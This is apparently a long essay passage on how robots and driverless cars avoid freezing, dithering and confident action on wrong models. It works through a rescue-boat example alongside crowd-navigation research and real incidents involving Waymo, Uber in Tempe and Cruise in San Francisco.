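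A step that the boat can undo may be almost as good as a report. Suppose the boat can see from the mouth of the channel whether the way is clear, and the delay from turning back there loses 0.5 lives. Heading for the channel is then worth 0.90 × 5 + 0.10 × (2.865 − 0.5) ≈ 4.74, nearly as much as with the drone, because the boat loses that time only when the channel is blocked. If people drown in the meantime, waiting at the dock is harder to reverse than it may look.

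Asking a human matters most when a mistake can't be undone and small risks add up. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, proved that, in general, an agent that has to learn what is safe will almost certainly cause a catastrophe unless it keeps asking a mentor for ever. But if the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn by ordinary methods, the agent can ask less and less often while its chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) applies the same approach to total irreversible damage. The amount by which the agent's damage exceeds the mentor's approaches zero as the operating period gets longer.

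Both results depend on a mentor who is available and safe. A coastguard officer can answer one boat within seconds, but a hundred boats may ask at once during a storm. Human helpers can be overloaded, as Waymo's were.

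## Preventing a robot from freezing

A robot freezes when it fails to act because every available action looks unacceptable, or because it keeps changing its choice. The rescue boat froze under maximin, because the rule ranked waiting first as soon as the range for q, the probability of an accident on the slow route, widened slightly. A boat can also freeze between two good options, or while it waits for a coastguard officer who is handling fifty other boats. These cases look the same to the swimmers but need different fixes. Better forecasts, for example, would not help a robot that is waiting for human approval.

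### Switching between two rescues

*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a small wheeled robot that simulated its possible actions before choosing one. Other robots stood in for people and drove towards a virtual hole, 60 centimetres square, in the floor of an arena. The first robot could save one of them by driving into its path, which would make it swerve to avoid a collision.

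Every half second, the rescuer simulated about 30 possible actions, each ten seconds into the future. If the "people" were equally safe whatever it did, it chose an action that was safe for itself. Otherwise it chose the action that was least dangerous for them, even at some risk to itself.

When one robot headed for the hole, the rescuer saved it every time. Winfield and colleagues then sent two towards the hole from equal distances. In 33 runs, the rescuer saved both robots in 3, only one in 16 and neither in 14. It sometimes failed even though it had enough time. *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* (Winfield, 2025) describes a run in which the rescuer could easily have reached one of the two but kept switching between them, because it could reverse its decision every half second and neither rescue was clearly better.

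Noise explains most of the successes. The two endangered robots never started from exactly the same positions or at exactly the same moment, so the simulation sometimes showed one in danger before the other. The rescuer then had only one rescue to consider for at least half a second, which gave it a head start. After saving the first robot, it went after the second if there was time. It would presumably have done worse with perfectly symmetrical starts.

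Winfield and colleagues could easily have added a rule for breaking ties, such as tossing a coin, but chose not to because they thought ethics, not engineering, should determine the rule. That is a fair point about which rule to use, since "save the nearest" and "toss a coin" treat people differently. But almost any rule would be better for both people than letting them fall in while the robot decides.

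Sticking to the first choice is the simplest way to stop a robot from dithering, but that choice rests on the worst forecast. Winfield's rescuer robot simulated the others as continuing in a straight line at their current speed, which they did not quite do. It repeated the simulation every half second, which corrected these errors as it got closer. If it had stuck to the choice it made at the first sign of danger, it might have driven to the wrong place.

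*The Irrational Machine* (Howard, 2025) lists many ways a route-planning robot can dither, and proposes remedies between these extremes. The robot can commit to a plan for a short time, or switch only if the new plan is better by more than a set margin. Suppose the boat measures b, the probability of a blocked channel, as it approaches the fork, and the readings flicker between 0.118 and 0.158. The break-even point is 0.138, so the fast channel looks better than the slow route by 0.31 at one moment and worse by 0.31 at the next. A boat that follows every reading keeps turning round. A boat that requires a gain of more than 0.5 before switching ignores the flicker but still turns back when b rises to 0.20, because the slow route is then better by 0.965.

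The margin can keep the boat on the worse route. If b settles at 0.165, for example, the boat stays in the fast channel even though the slow route would be better by 0.42. But as long as the estimates are right, the loss from staying can never exceed the margin.

Howard also describes a robot that never starts. Suppose a boat's software assigns a penalty of 0.01 lives to starting the engine, and each minute of delay loses 0.3 lives. Half a second of delay then loses only 0.0025 lives. If the software considers only the next half second, waiting looks better than starting, so the boat waits and makes the same comparison again. After ten minutes, it has lost three lives to avoid a penalty of 0.01. The remedy is to compare whole plans, since the penalty for starting the engine applies whenever the boat leaves.

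Too much commitment can trap a machine just as effectively as indecision. Howard recalls a drive in the Czech Republic on which a satellite navigation system kept directing the car back to a closed motorway. The system had a settled plan and no way to learn from the closure.

### Forecasts that leave no safe path

Robots in crowds can freeze even when they have a clear goal and no rival plan. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) describes one cause, the "uncertainty explosion": the further ahead a robot looks, the less accurately it can predict where each person will be. If a forecast of someone's velocity may be wrong by up to half a metre per second in any direction, then after two seconds that person could be anywhere in a circle with an area of 3.1 square metres. Six such circles cover up to 19 square metres, which is most of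 the floor of a small canteen, so a robot that has to avoid all of them stops.

Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the Robot*, found that more accurate forecasts are not enough to prevent freezing. A planner with perfect forecasts of where everyone will walk does at least as well as any other planner that treats people's paths as fixed. Yet in a dense crowd, even this planner may rate every path as too dangerous. Trautman and Patel repeat the argument in *Real Time Crowd Navigation From First Principles of Probability Theory*.

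Suppose two people are walking towards the robot with a gap of 40 centimetres between them, and the robot needs 70. If the forecast assumes they are unaware of the robot, the predicted gap stays at 40 centimetres however precise the forecast is, and the robot stops. Real people would each move aside by 15 centimetres, which would give the robot enough room. In his thesis, Trautman concludes that a robot that models people as ignoring it will always freeze if the crowd is dense enough.

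The remedy is to forecast the paths of the robot and the people together. Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, start with a separate forecast for each person and for the robot. They then multiply the probability of each combination of paths by a factor for every pair at every moment:

factor = 1 − α × exp(−distance ÷ 2h²)

Here α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly people avoid each other, and h sets how much room they leave. If α is 0.99 and 2h² is 0.5 metres, the factor is 0.01 for two people in the same spot, about 0.87 when they are a metre apart, and about 0.98 at two metres. This makes combinations of paths that bend around each other the most probable. The robot finds the most probable combination, takes the first step of its own path, then looks again and repeats the process.

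A cruder model would assume that people give way to the robot whatever it does. Trautman and Krause rejected this model because the robot would then behave as if it controlled the crowd. In the joint model, the robot has to give way too.

Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested the idea in a university cafeteria at lunchtime, completing 488 runs over about three months. The robot had to cross six metres of floor among customers who had no instructions. A run counted as unsafe if the robot could not get through without a collision. A planner that expected no cooperation from people was unsafe in 63 per cent of its 126 runs, compared with 19 per cent of 108 runs for the best cooperative planner.

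Above 0.8 people per square metre, nearly shoulder to shoulder, every automatic planner consistently failed, including the cooperative one. People steering the robot by remote control did better than the planners at every density. A member of the team also stayed within a few metres of the robot in case of emergency, which probably affected how the crowd behaved. The first version of the robot was almost invisible in a crowd, and people can't make way for a robot they don't notice, so the team gave it extra camera arms, a tablet for a face and a sun hat.

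Many later tests can't show whether people would make way for a robot. *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (2026) uses a popular simulator, CrowdNav++, in which 20 simulated people avoid one another but do not react to the robot. The robot can't get through by barging, but it also can't benefit from the cooperation that unfreezes robots in real crowds. In *HiCrowd*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a robot that looks for a group walking in a suitable direction and follows it. They used both recordings of people and simulated people who reacted to the robot. It froze less than its rivals, and it could use gaps that people had already opened for one another.

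### Limits that only waiting satisfies

Even with good forecasts and a cooperative crowd, a robot can freeze because one of its own rules forbids it to move. With a 5 per cent limit on the passenger's risk of death, the boat is allowed to take only the slow route when q is 0.01. But if q could be as high as 0.20 after a storm, a boat that must be certain of respecting the limit has to wait, even if q is actually still 0.01 and the slow route is still worth 2.865.

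The boat's calculation is correct, but the rule leaves out the five people in the water, so waiting always satisfies the limit. Relaxing the limit only when no action satisfies it would therefore not help, because waiting always does.

The designers can use evidence to reopen the slow route. If boats complete 59 trips after the storm without an accident, the designers can be 95 per cent confident that q is below 0.05. Boats can't collect this evidence at the dock, so the service would have to send them out without passengers, preferably before the next emergency.

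A new option may be quicker. The boat could leave its passenger on a safe platform and then take the slow route, which doesn't put the passenger at risk. If this takes five minutes and each minute loses 0.3 lives, the trip is worth 3 × 0.80 − 1.5 = 0.9 even if q is 0.20.

The designers could also replace the limit with a penalty for exceeding it. When q is 0.20, the slow route exceeds the limit by 15 percentage points and has an expected value of 0.30. Any penalty above 0.02 per percentage point would therefore keep the boat at the dock. A smaller penalty would allow the boat to leave, but would give up part of the protection that the limit was meant to provide.

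### A constraint against almost everything

A general constraint against causing harm may forbid far more than a rescue. William MacAskill and Andreas Mogensen argue in *The Paralysis Argument* (2021) that such a constraint implies we should do as little as possible.

A drive to the shops delays other people and so changes who is born, as does helping the old lady in Greaves's example. Over the following centuries, the drive will very probably cause many people to die earlier and about as many to live longer. If causing a death is exactly as bad as preventing one is good, these effects cancel in expectation. But on the view that killing is worse than failing to prevent a death, the deaths the drive hastens outweigh those it delays. If the driver stays at home, other people will die instead, but she will only have allowed those deaths. On this view, she should therefore stay at home and do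 as little as she can.

The same reasoning would stop the boat. Suppose that the remote effects of a trip cause one death and prevent another. The two deaths cancel on the equal-weight view. On the view that gives killing a weight of 20, the pair is worth 1 − 20 = −19 if that weight applies to every death the boat causes. With equal credence in the two views, the trip loses 9.5, while the fast channel is worth only 3.45. The boat should therefore stay at the dock if the chance of one such pair of deaths exceeds about 36 per cent.

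Chance and other people's choices come between the driver and these deaths, but that isn't enough to excuse her, since we blame a factory owner whose waste poisons people far downstream. Perhaps the difference is that the owner can foresee a specific danger and the driver can't. But she can foresee that her driving will eventually kill *someone*, so anyone who excuses her on this ground has to explain why it matters that she doesn't know whom.

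Others would consider each person's prospects when the driver sets off. The drive gives everyone about the same chance of living longer as of dying earlier, so nobody has grounds to object in advance. Like a separate limit on the risk to each possible victim, this approach permits many predictable deaths if the risk is spread over enough people. It is also hard to apply to people who will exist only if she makes the trip, because they have no earlier prospects to compare.

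There is also some doubt about whether staying at home counts as doing nothing, especially for a machine. Engineers decide what the boat does when no action passes its tests, so waiting is a behaviour they built. It is hard to see why they should answer for deaths in the channel but not for deaths that follow from waiting.

MacAskill and Mogensen think the most promising response is to accept a very demanding duty to benefit others, with a focus on the long term. The good an act is expected to do for the far future can then outweigh the harm it will cause. People could leave the house, but mainly for projects whose long-term effects they could judge to be good. If we are clueless about such effects, this response justifies few actions.

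A designer should specify which harm a prohibition covers and whom it protects, because a boat forbidden to cause any harm to anyone could not leave the dock. A boat that must only limit the risk to its passenger can still rescue people, at least when it has enough evidence.

### Waiting for permission

The off-switch game assumes that a person is available to answer, and a robot that depends on her can freeze when too many other robots need her at once. This happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of the city and knocked out its traffic lights. Waymo had about 1,000 driverless taxis there. They treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm the safest choice. The worker advises the taxi but does not drive it.

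In its own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a surge in requests for confirmation. The resulting backlog delayed answers, which added to the congestion on already jammed streets. Waymo suspended the service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

So the cars could usually handle a dark junction, and the weak point was the queue for remote help. Suppose that remote staff can answer ten requests a minute. If eight a minute arrive at random, a standard queueing model gives an average wait of about 30 seconds for an answer. At 9.5 a minute, the average is two minutes. At twelve a minute, the queue grows by two every minute, so a car that asks after an hour waits about twelve minutes. Staffing that is enough on ordinary days can therefore fail suddenly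 when one event makes many cars ask the same question.

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that tow-truck operators spent hours removing the cars. The mayor, Daniel Lurie, said he had heard that some were blocking emergency vehicles and had phoned Waymo's chief executive to have them moved. Before Waymo published its explanation, experts suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection, but their main criticism doesn't depend on the cause. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the American road safety regulator, pointed out that California loses power all the time. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, feared it could happen again in an earthquake.

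Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, objected that the cars appeared to stop in junctions and active lanes. He has long wanted the industry's standard to set a minimum for what counts as a safe stop. He also noted that some cars were blocking others, so staff might have had to free certain cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately. Smith speculated that a poor system for sorting requests could have made the delays much worse than a shortage of staff alone would have. He and the law professor Matthew Wansley had already called for emergency plans that cover lost communications and overwhelmed remote assistants.

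Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. It is now giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also promised to improve its emergency plans and training for first responders.

The software change should reduce the number of requests, which is the right target if the backlog was the problem. But hundreds of cars may still have to ask about something else at the same time. The change also removes a check by remote workers. Waymo didn't report how often that check had stopped a car from making a mistake, so outsiders can't tell how much safety the company gave up for speed.

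A deadline would help with the remaining requests. The boat's drone report on the channel was worth a wait of about four minutes, and an equally informative answer from a coastguard officer would be worth the same wait. If no answer comes by then, the boat should act on its own best estimate. It could also wait somewhere useful, such as the fork between the two routes. A taxi could pull out of traffic before asking, so that a slow answer delays only its own passenger.

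### Remedies tested in 2026

Freezing is easiest to measure in simulated crowds, where researchers can repeat the same situation many times. Several remedies from 2026 reduce freezing, and their tests also recorded how often the robot hit someone.

One remedy is to adjust the margin of error around each forecast as the robot moves. The robot draws a region around the place where it expects a person to be, and afterwards checks whether the person was inside it. For a target of 90 per cent, a basic form of the rule is:

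new size = old size + γ × (miss − 0.10)

Here "miss" is 1 if the person was outside the region and 0 otherwise. If γ is 10 centimetres, each miss adds 9 centimetres and each hit takes away 1. The region's size stays steady when one forecast in ten misses. A robot with this rule doesn't need a fixed margin large enough for the worst crowd it might meet.

*Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (Li, Guo and Li, 2026) also changed the shape of the region, from a circle to an ellipse. Forecast errors are often much larger in one direction than in others, and a circle has to grow in every direction to cover them. Using ellipses reduced the average area from 0.885 to 0.352 square metres, which leaves the robot more room to move. The ellipses also contained the person more often than the circles did, but their coverage of 79 to 88 per cent was still below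 the 90 per cent target.

Li and colleagues then tested the robot in crowds that moved differently from those in its training. The table gives the results for one test, in which a fast stream of people crossed the robot's route. The first two methods, social force and ORCA, follow fixed rules, and the others learned from simulations. Social force treats people as if they repelled the robot. ORCA relies on each side doing half of the avoiding, as *TASC* (2026) explains.

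| Method | Reached the goal | Collided | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social force | 1.8% | 16.8% | 81.4% |
| ORCA | 16.2% | 29.8% | 53.9% |
| CrowdNav++ planner | 60.6% | 39.4% | 0% |
| GenSafeNav | 70.6% | 26.8% | 2.6% |
| Li and colleagues | 77.7% | 21.4% | 1.0% |

The rule-based robots mostly ran out of time, while the learned ones almost always kept moving and sometimes hit people. The new method did best overall. Across all three tests with unfamiliar crowds, it ran out of time in less than 2 per cent of runs but collided in 13 to 24 per cent, compared with 2.2 per cent in familiar crowds.

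Another remedy, which *CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) calls "relax-then-verify", is for limits that are too strict for the planner to satisfy. The planner first treats the error regions as penalties, so it can always produce a plan. A separate check then tests the whole plan against the regions. If the plan fails, the robot tests simpler moves, such as slowing down, turning or holding still. If none passes, it brakes and records that it had no verified action.

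Guo and colleagues prove a limit on how often the robot comes too close to someone:

share of steps too close ≤ target + a term that shrinks with time + share of steps with an undetected person or no verified action

The guarantee is weak in a crowd so dense that the robot seldom has a verified action, because the last term is then large and the limit is too loose to be of much use.

In one test, the robot walked against a flow of eight people. A planner that imposed adaptive regions as strict limits took 102 seconds on average and never reached the goal in time. With relax-then-verify, the robot took 39 seconds and succeeded in nine runs out of ten. Across all the main tests, with up to twelve people, it succeeded at least 80 per cent of the time and collided at most 10 per cent of the time.

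These percentages come from only ten runs per setting. Even if a robot has no collisions in ten runs, its true collision rate could be as high as 26 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. A run counts as a success if the robot reaches the goal in time, even if it hits someone. In a separate test of the method's parts, with eight people walking in all directions, every run succeeded although 20 per cent involved a collision. The benefit of the verification step is also uncertain, because it increased the average closest distance from 0.52 to 0.56 metres, which is small compared with the variation between runs.

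Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, trained a robot for denser crowds instead. They trained it with 11 to 16 people in an area of nine square metres and tested it with up to 21. During training, the robot lost points for coming close to people, but the penalty per person shrank as the crowd grew. Otherwise, the total penalty in a dense crowd could have outweighed the reward for reaching the goal.

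With 21 people, the robot reached its goal without touching anyone in 86.4 per cent of 500 runs. The two next-best methods both achieved 74.8 per cent, and one of them had perfect information about everyone's position and velocity. The robot was stationary less than 1 per cent of the time. It reached the goal in nearly every run, so almost all of its failures were collisions. All the tests were simulations in which the people followed programmed rules.

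Zhang and colleagues also found that such a robot can be fragile. It normally takes account of only a fixed number of the nearest people. When they removed this cap, the robot still succeeded about 95 per cent of the time in crowds of up to 15. Its success rate fell to 25 per cent with 17 people, one more than the largest crowd in its training, and to 2 per cent with 21.

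## Preventing confident action on a wrong model

A robot that never freezes can still do harm by acting promptly on a wrong model of its surroundings. Suppose the rescue boat's camera software labels a swimmer's head as a drifting buoy. Given that label, holding course at full speed is the right choice, because hitting a buoy does little damage and a detour takes time. A different decision rule would probably lead to the same choice if the label were the same. Investigators of two driverless-car accidents traced this kind of failure almost moment by moment, because the cars had recorded their classifications and forecasts.

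### Tempe, March 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo with experimental Uber driving software hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, examined the car's data. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this timeline, which begins with the car travelling at 44 mph:

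| Seconds before impact | Software's label for the woman | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
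| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. It couldn't calculate a speed from a single position, so it usually forecast that the object would stay where it was. If the label lasted a little longer, the software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, no forecast put anything in the car's path, so continuing to drive was correct according to the model. The discarded positions would have shown something crossing the road.

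The car then planned to steer around the object, but 0.3 seconds later there was no room. Uber worried about false alarms, so it had programmed the car not to brake during the first second of an emergency. After that second, the car would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if braking could prevent the collision. By then braking couldn't prevent it, so the car sounded an alert and prepared to slow down gradually. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

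The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. She had been looking down for five of the last six seconds. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one the previous autumn, and the car gave her no alert when the one-second pause began. The human fallback therefore required constant attention to a car that usually drove itself, which is hard for anyone to sustain.

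The software driving the car did not treat crossing the road as a likely goal for a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, even though Uber trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers and the operators routinely encountered them.

A better fallback would have been to slow down when the labels became unstable. If the car had braked gently, at 2 metres per second squared, from 3.8 seconds before impact, it would have reached the woman's path almost a second later and at about 24 mph. Even if it had started braking only 1.2 seconds before impact, at the software's normal limit of 7 metres per second squared, the impact speed would have fallen to about 23 mph, assuming the quicker build-up of braking that Uber later allowed. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes could not rank conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations,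 which assumed ideal sensors, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day. When it resumed nine months later, the software kept an object's history when its label changed and no longer delayed emergency braking. By late 2019, Uber was testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at up to 25 mph. It agreed to sell the division to Aurora, another self-driving company, in December 2020.

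### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a woman in a San Francisco crosswalk stopped because oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human driver in a Nissan hit her and fled, and the impact threw her in front of a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, pieced together a timeline from the reports that Cruise commissioned:

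- 4.8 seconds before the Cruise car hit her, its forecasts for the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but the software did not consider that possibility.
- At 2.9 seconds, the Nissan hit her. The Cruise software lost track of her about a second later and afterwards identified her only intermittently.
- At 0.78 seconds, she entered the Cruise car's lane. Immediate braking would have avoided her, but the software did not command it until 0.25 seconds before impact.
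- The car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with a front wheel, and stopped 1.78 seconds after impact.
- A twentieth of a second later, it began to pull over. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph and came to rest 8.8 seconds after impact.

The woman survived with serious injuries. Carrier Management (2024) summarises three errors that the engineering firm Exponent found: the software failed to detect where she was, misidentified the part of the car that had hit her, and got the car's position wrong. In the software's model, something had struck the side of the car, so the car left the traffic lane, which is usually sensible after a minor side collision.

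Engineers call the goal of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the term means only a stable stop intended to reduce crash risk, so the risk need not be minimal.

The car should have stayed where it was until someone had looked. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already pulling over. Exponent acknowledged that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and investigated before driving on.

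California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, accusing the company of not disclosing that the car had dragged the woman. In November, Cruise recalled its software because it could make a car pull over after a collision when it should have stayed still, according to NHTSA, the federal road safety agency. Axios reported in *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) that the chief executive resigned, nine other executives lost their jobs and the company laid off 24 per cent of its staff. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work in December 2024.

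### Emergency scenes and roadworks

A driverless car can also do harm without touching anyone. On 8 July 2026, Jonathan Morrison, the head of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), wrote to the developers of driverless cars about "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders (NHTSA, 2026). Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Morrison called this a "functional insufficiency", which in safety engineering means that a system works as built but is inadequate for the situation. Exponent similarly identified no hardware or software fault as the source of the Cruise accident.

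Morrison rejected the excuse that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases" and announced meetings by the end of July to hear the developers' solutions. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) says his target was plainly Waymo, which declined to comment. NHTSA had not opened a formal investigation at that point. The press release issued with the letter, NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, says the agency had begun work on performance standards and new safety guidance. Texas had already acted in June, with rules that will require licences and emergency-response plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

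Six days before the letter, Waymo had described some relevant changes when it recalled the software in 3,871 cars. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers cars that drove at speed into freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed off a lane. The software had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo's update addressed both causes and also improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles in such zones. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

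Less than five months later, California ordered Waymo off its freeways after further encounters with construction zones, on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo, which had offered freeway driving in five of its 13 areas, then paused it across the country. The new encounters may have had a different cause from those in May, but the June update did not make the cars reliable around roadworks.

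### How typical the failures are

Accidents attract attention because they are unusual, so they are a poor guide to average safety. According to the report that Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities commission, the October accident was the first time in over five million miles that one of its cars had injured a pedestrian. A single event gives only an imprecise estimate of the rate, and the usual 95 per cent interval runs from one injury per 200 million miles to one per 900,000.

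Waymo has a longer record, and its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* says the cars are already making roads safer. In 2025 the company's researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers and found 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. This is strong evidence about ordinary city driving, but it covers the period before Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, so it can't establish how safe the cars are near freeway roadworks. Deaths are even harder to compare, because American drivers average only a little over one per 100 million miles.

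A low average can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose a driverless car has a fifth of the human crash rate on 999 miles out of every 1,000, and 50 times the human rate on the remaining mile, close to accidents and roadworks. Its overall rate is 0.999 × 0.2 + 0.001 × 50 ≈ 0.25 times the human rate. Replacing it with a human driver would make the roads more dangerous, yet a fifth of its crashes would happen on that one mile in a thousand. And if a car delays an ambulance without hitting anything, crash statistics omit the harm to the patient.

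Incident reports describe the times a rule failed, but not how often it helped. Nobody can tell from the Tempe report how many needless emergency stops Uber's one-second pause prevented. Such stops may be dangerous because a driver behind can fail to react. Other vehicles rear-ended Uber's self-driving cars in 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving them, but the report does not establish how many of those collisions followed sudden braking. Morrison's letter likewise gives no count of the incidents, or of the emergency scenes that driverless cars passed without trouble.

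The choice of investigator matters too. The law firm that wrote the main Cruise report worked for both Cruise and General Motors, did not interview the regulators, and did not review the safety of the cars. Bryant Walker Smith (2024) observed that the report documents Cruise's internal discussions at length but omits General Motors' own. Reconstructions also rely on assumptions about what would have happened otherwise. For example, Uber's revised software avoided the Tempe crash in the company's simulation, but Uber's engineers had revised it with that crash in mind.

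### Recognising an unfamiliar situation

A model's confidence is a poor alarm, because the probabilities of the explanations it contains always add up to 1. Suppose the rescue boat's sonar returns an odd reading at the mouth of the fast channel. The reading has a probability of one in 1,000 if the channel is clear and one in 100,000 if it is blocked. With b, the probability of a blocked channel, at 0.10 beforehand, Bayes' rule gives:

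P(clear given reading) = (0.90 × 0.001) ÷ (0.90 × 0.001 + 0.10 × 0.00001) ≈ 0.999

The boat's software now rates the channel as almost certainly clear. But the denominator of the fraction, the probability of getting such a reading at all, is only about 0.0009. Either something rare has happened or there is a third explanation, such as a drifting net. The software should therefore monitor how well its best explanation fits the reading, as well as how much more probable it is than the others.

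A self-driving car can also check whether its account of the world makes sense over time. Objects don't alternate between being vehicles and bicycles, and a pedestrian doesn't vanish after a car hits her a few feet away. Counting label changes, or keeping a lost pedestrian in the model as "somewhere near here", would have raised an alarm in both accidents without any new sensor. In San Francisco, one crude check did help. The trapped woman's body made a wheel spin, the software registered that the car was not moving normally, and the car stopped. It might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet. The check detected only a mismatch between expected and actual movement, not a person.

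Another approach is to check one system against another. Waymo describes a separate safety system that tests each planned path against physical limits and traffic laws, and a slower model that combines vision and language to interpret unfamiliar scenes. A second system helps only if it doesn't share the first one's mistake. A checker that relied on Cruise's "side impact" classification would probably have approved the pullover too. Volvo's emergency braking was a better check on Uber's software because it was developed separately and used its own sensors.

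Alarms for rare events are mostly false. Suppose the boat meets a truly unfamiliar situation on one trip in 1,000, and the alarm detects 90 per cent of these but also sounds on 1 per cent of ordinary trips. When it sounds, the probability that something is really wrong is:

(0.001 × 0.90) ÷ (0.001 × 0.90 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.083

About eleven alarms in twelve are false, so the operators will soon be tempted to switch the alarm off if the fallback is disruptive every time. Uber's worry about false alarms was reasonable, but waiting a second before responding was a bad way to deal with them. After removing the delay, the company reported no increase in needless hard braking at its new limit of 25 mph.

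### Choosing the fallback by its consequences

Stopping feels like the neutral choice, but it is an action with consequences like any other. The same response can be right in one situation and dangerous in the next:

| Situation | Suitable fallback | Dangerous fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable label on an object ahead | Slow down early | Drive on until the label settles |
| Possible person under the car | Stay still | Pull over |
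| Ambulance approaching from behind | Pull over | Stay still |
| Flooded lane ahead | Stop before the water | Slow down and continue |
| Slow answer from remote staff | Wait outside the junction | Wait inside it |

The last row resembles the case of the Waymo taxis in San Francisco's blackout. The flooded lane example comes from another Waymo recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). On faster roads, cars that detected a lane too flooded to cross might slow down but not stop, so detecting the danger did not ensure that they responded correctly.

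A designer can compare fallbacks by working out how probable a hidden danger must be to change the choice. Suppose a car has just had a collision. Waiting in the lane for a remote worker to look has an expected harm of 1, and moving with a person underneath has a harm of 1,000. The car should stay still if the probability that someone is underneath is above 0.001. If a pedestrian disappeared just in front of the car, the probability is far higher than that. But if the car has stopped on a railway crossing, waiting might have an expected harm of 500, which raises the threshold to 0.5.

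The same comparison applies when the boat's alarm sounds at the mouth of the fast channel. Suppose the probability is 0.083 that the channel holds a danger missing from the model, and that entering would then kill the passenger and save nobody. That outcome averages −10.5 across the two moral views. If the alarm is false, the fast channel is worth its usual 3.45. Turning back for the slow route is worth 2.865, less 0.5 for the delay. Asking a coastguard officer who can recognise the danger takes a minute, which loses 0.3 lives.

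- Carry on: 0.917 × 3.45 + 0.083 × (−10.5) ≈ 2.29
- Turn back: 2.865 − 0.5 ≈ 2.37
- Ask, then choose: 0.917 × 3.45 + 0.083 × 2.365 − 0.3 ≈ 3.06
- Stop and stay there: 0

Asking is best if the answer comes within about three minutes. After that the boat should turn back, although carrying on is almost as good. Stopping for good is by far the worst choice, even though it is the only one that can't hurt the passenger.

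These calculations require a rough probability for a danger that nobody has identified. The designers faced the same difficulty with outcomes missing from their table. The alarm's record provides an estimate, but only for the kinds of danger that testers have included. The comparison also assumes that the danger doesn't affect the slow route. If the estimate of the boat's position is wrong, both routes may be unsafe, and it may be safer to slow down and find out where the boat is.

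Remote help can't be the only fallback, because the answer may be poor or, as in the blackout, slow to arrive. In a letter to NHTSA, Senator Ed Markey (2026) reported that companies' policies and qualifications for remote assistants vary widely.

### Testing with cases the designers did not foresee

Replaying past accidents is necessary, but a system can pass those tests because engineers have fixed those specific cases. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because of how its cars behaved around stopped school buses. The NTSB is investigating further incidents with school buses that occurred in Austin in January 2026.

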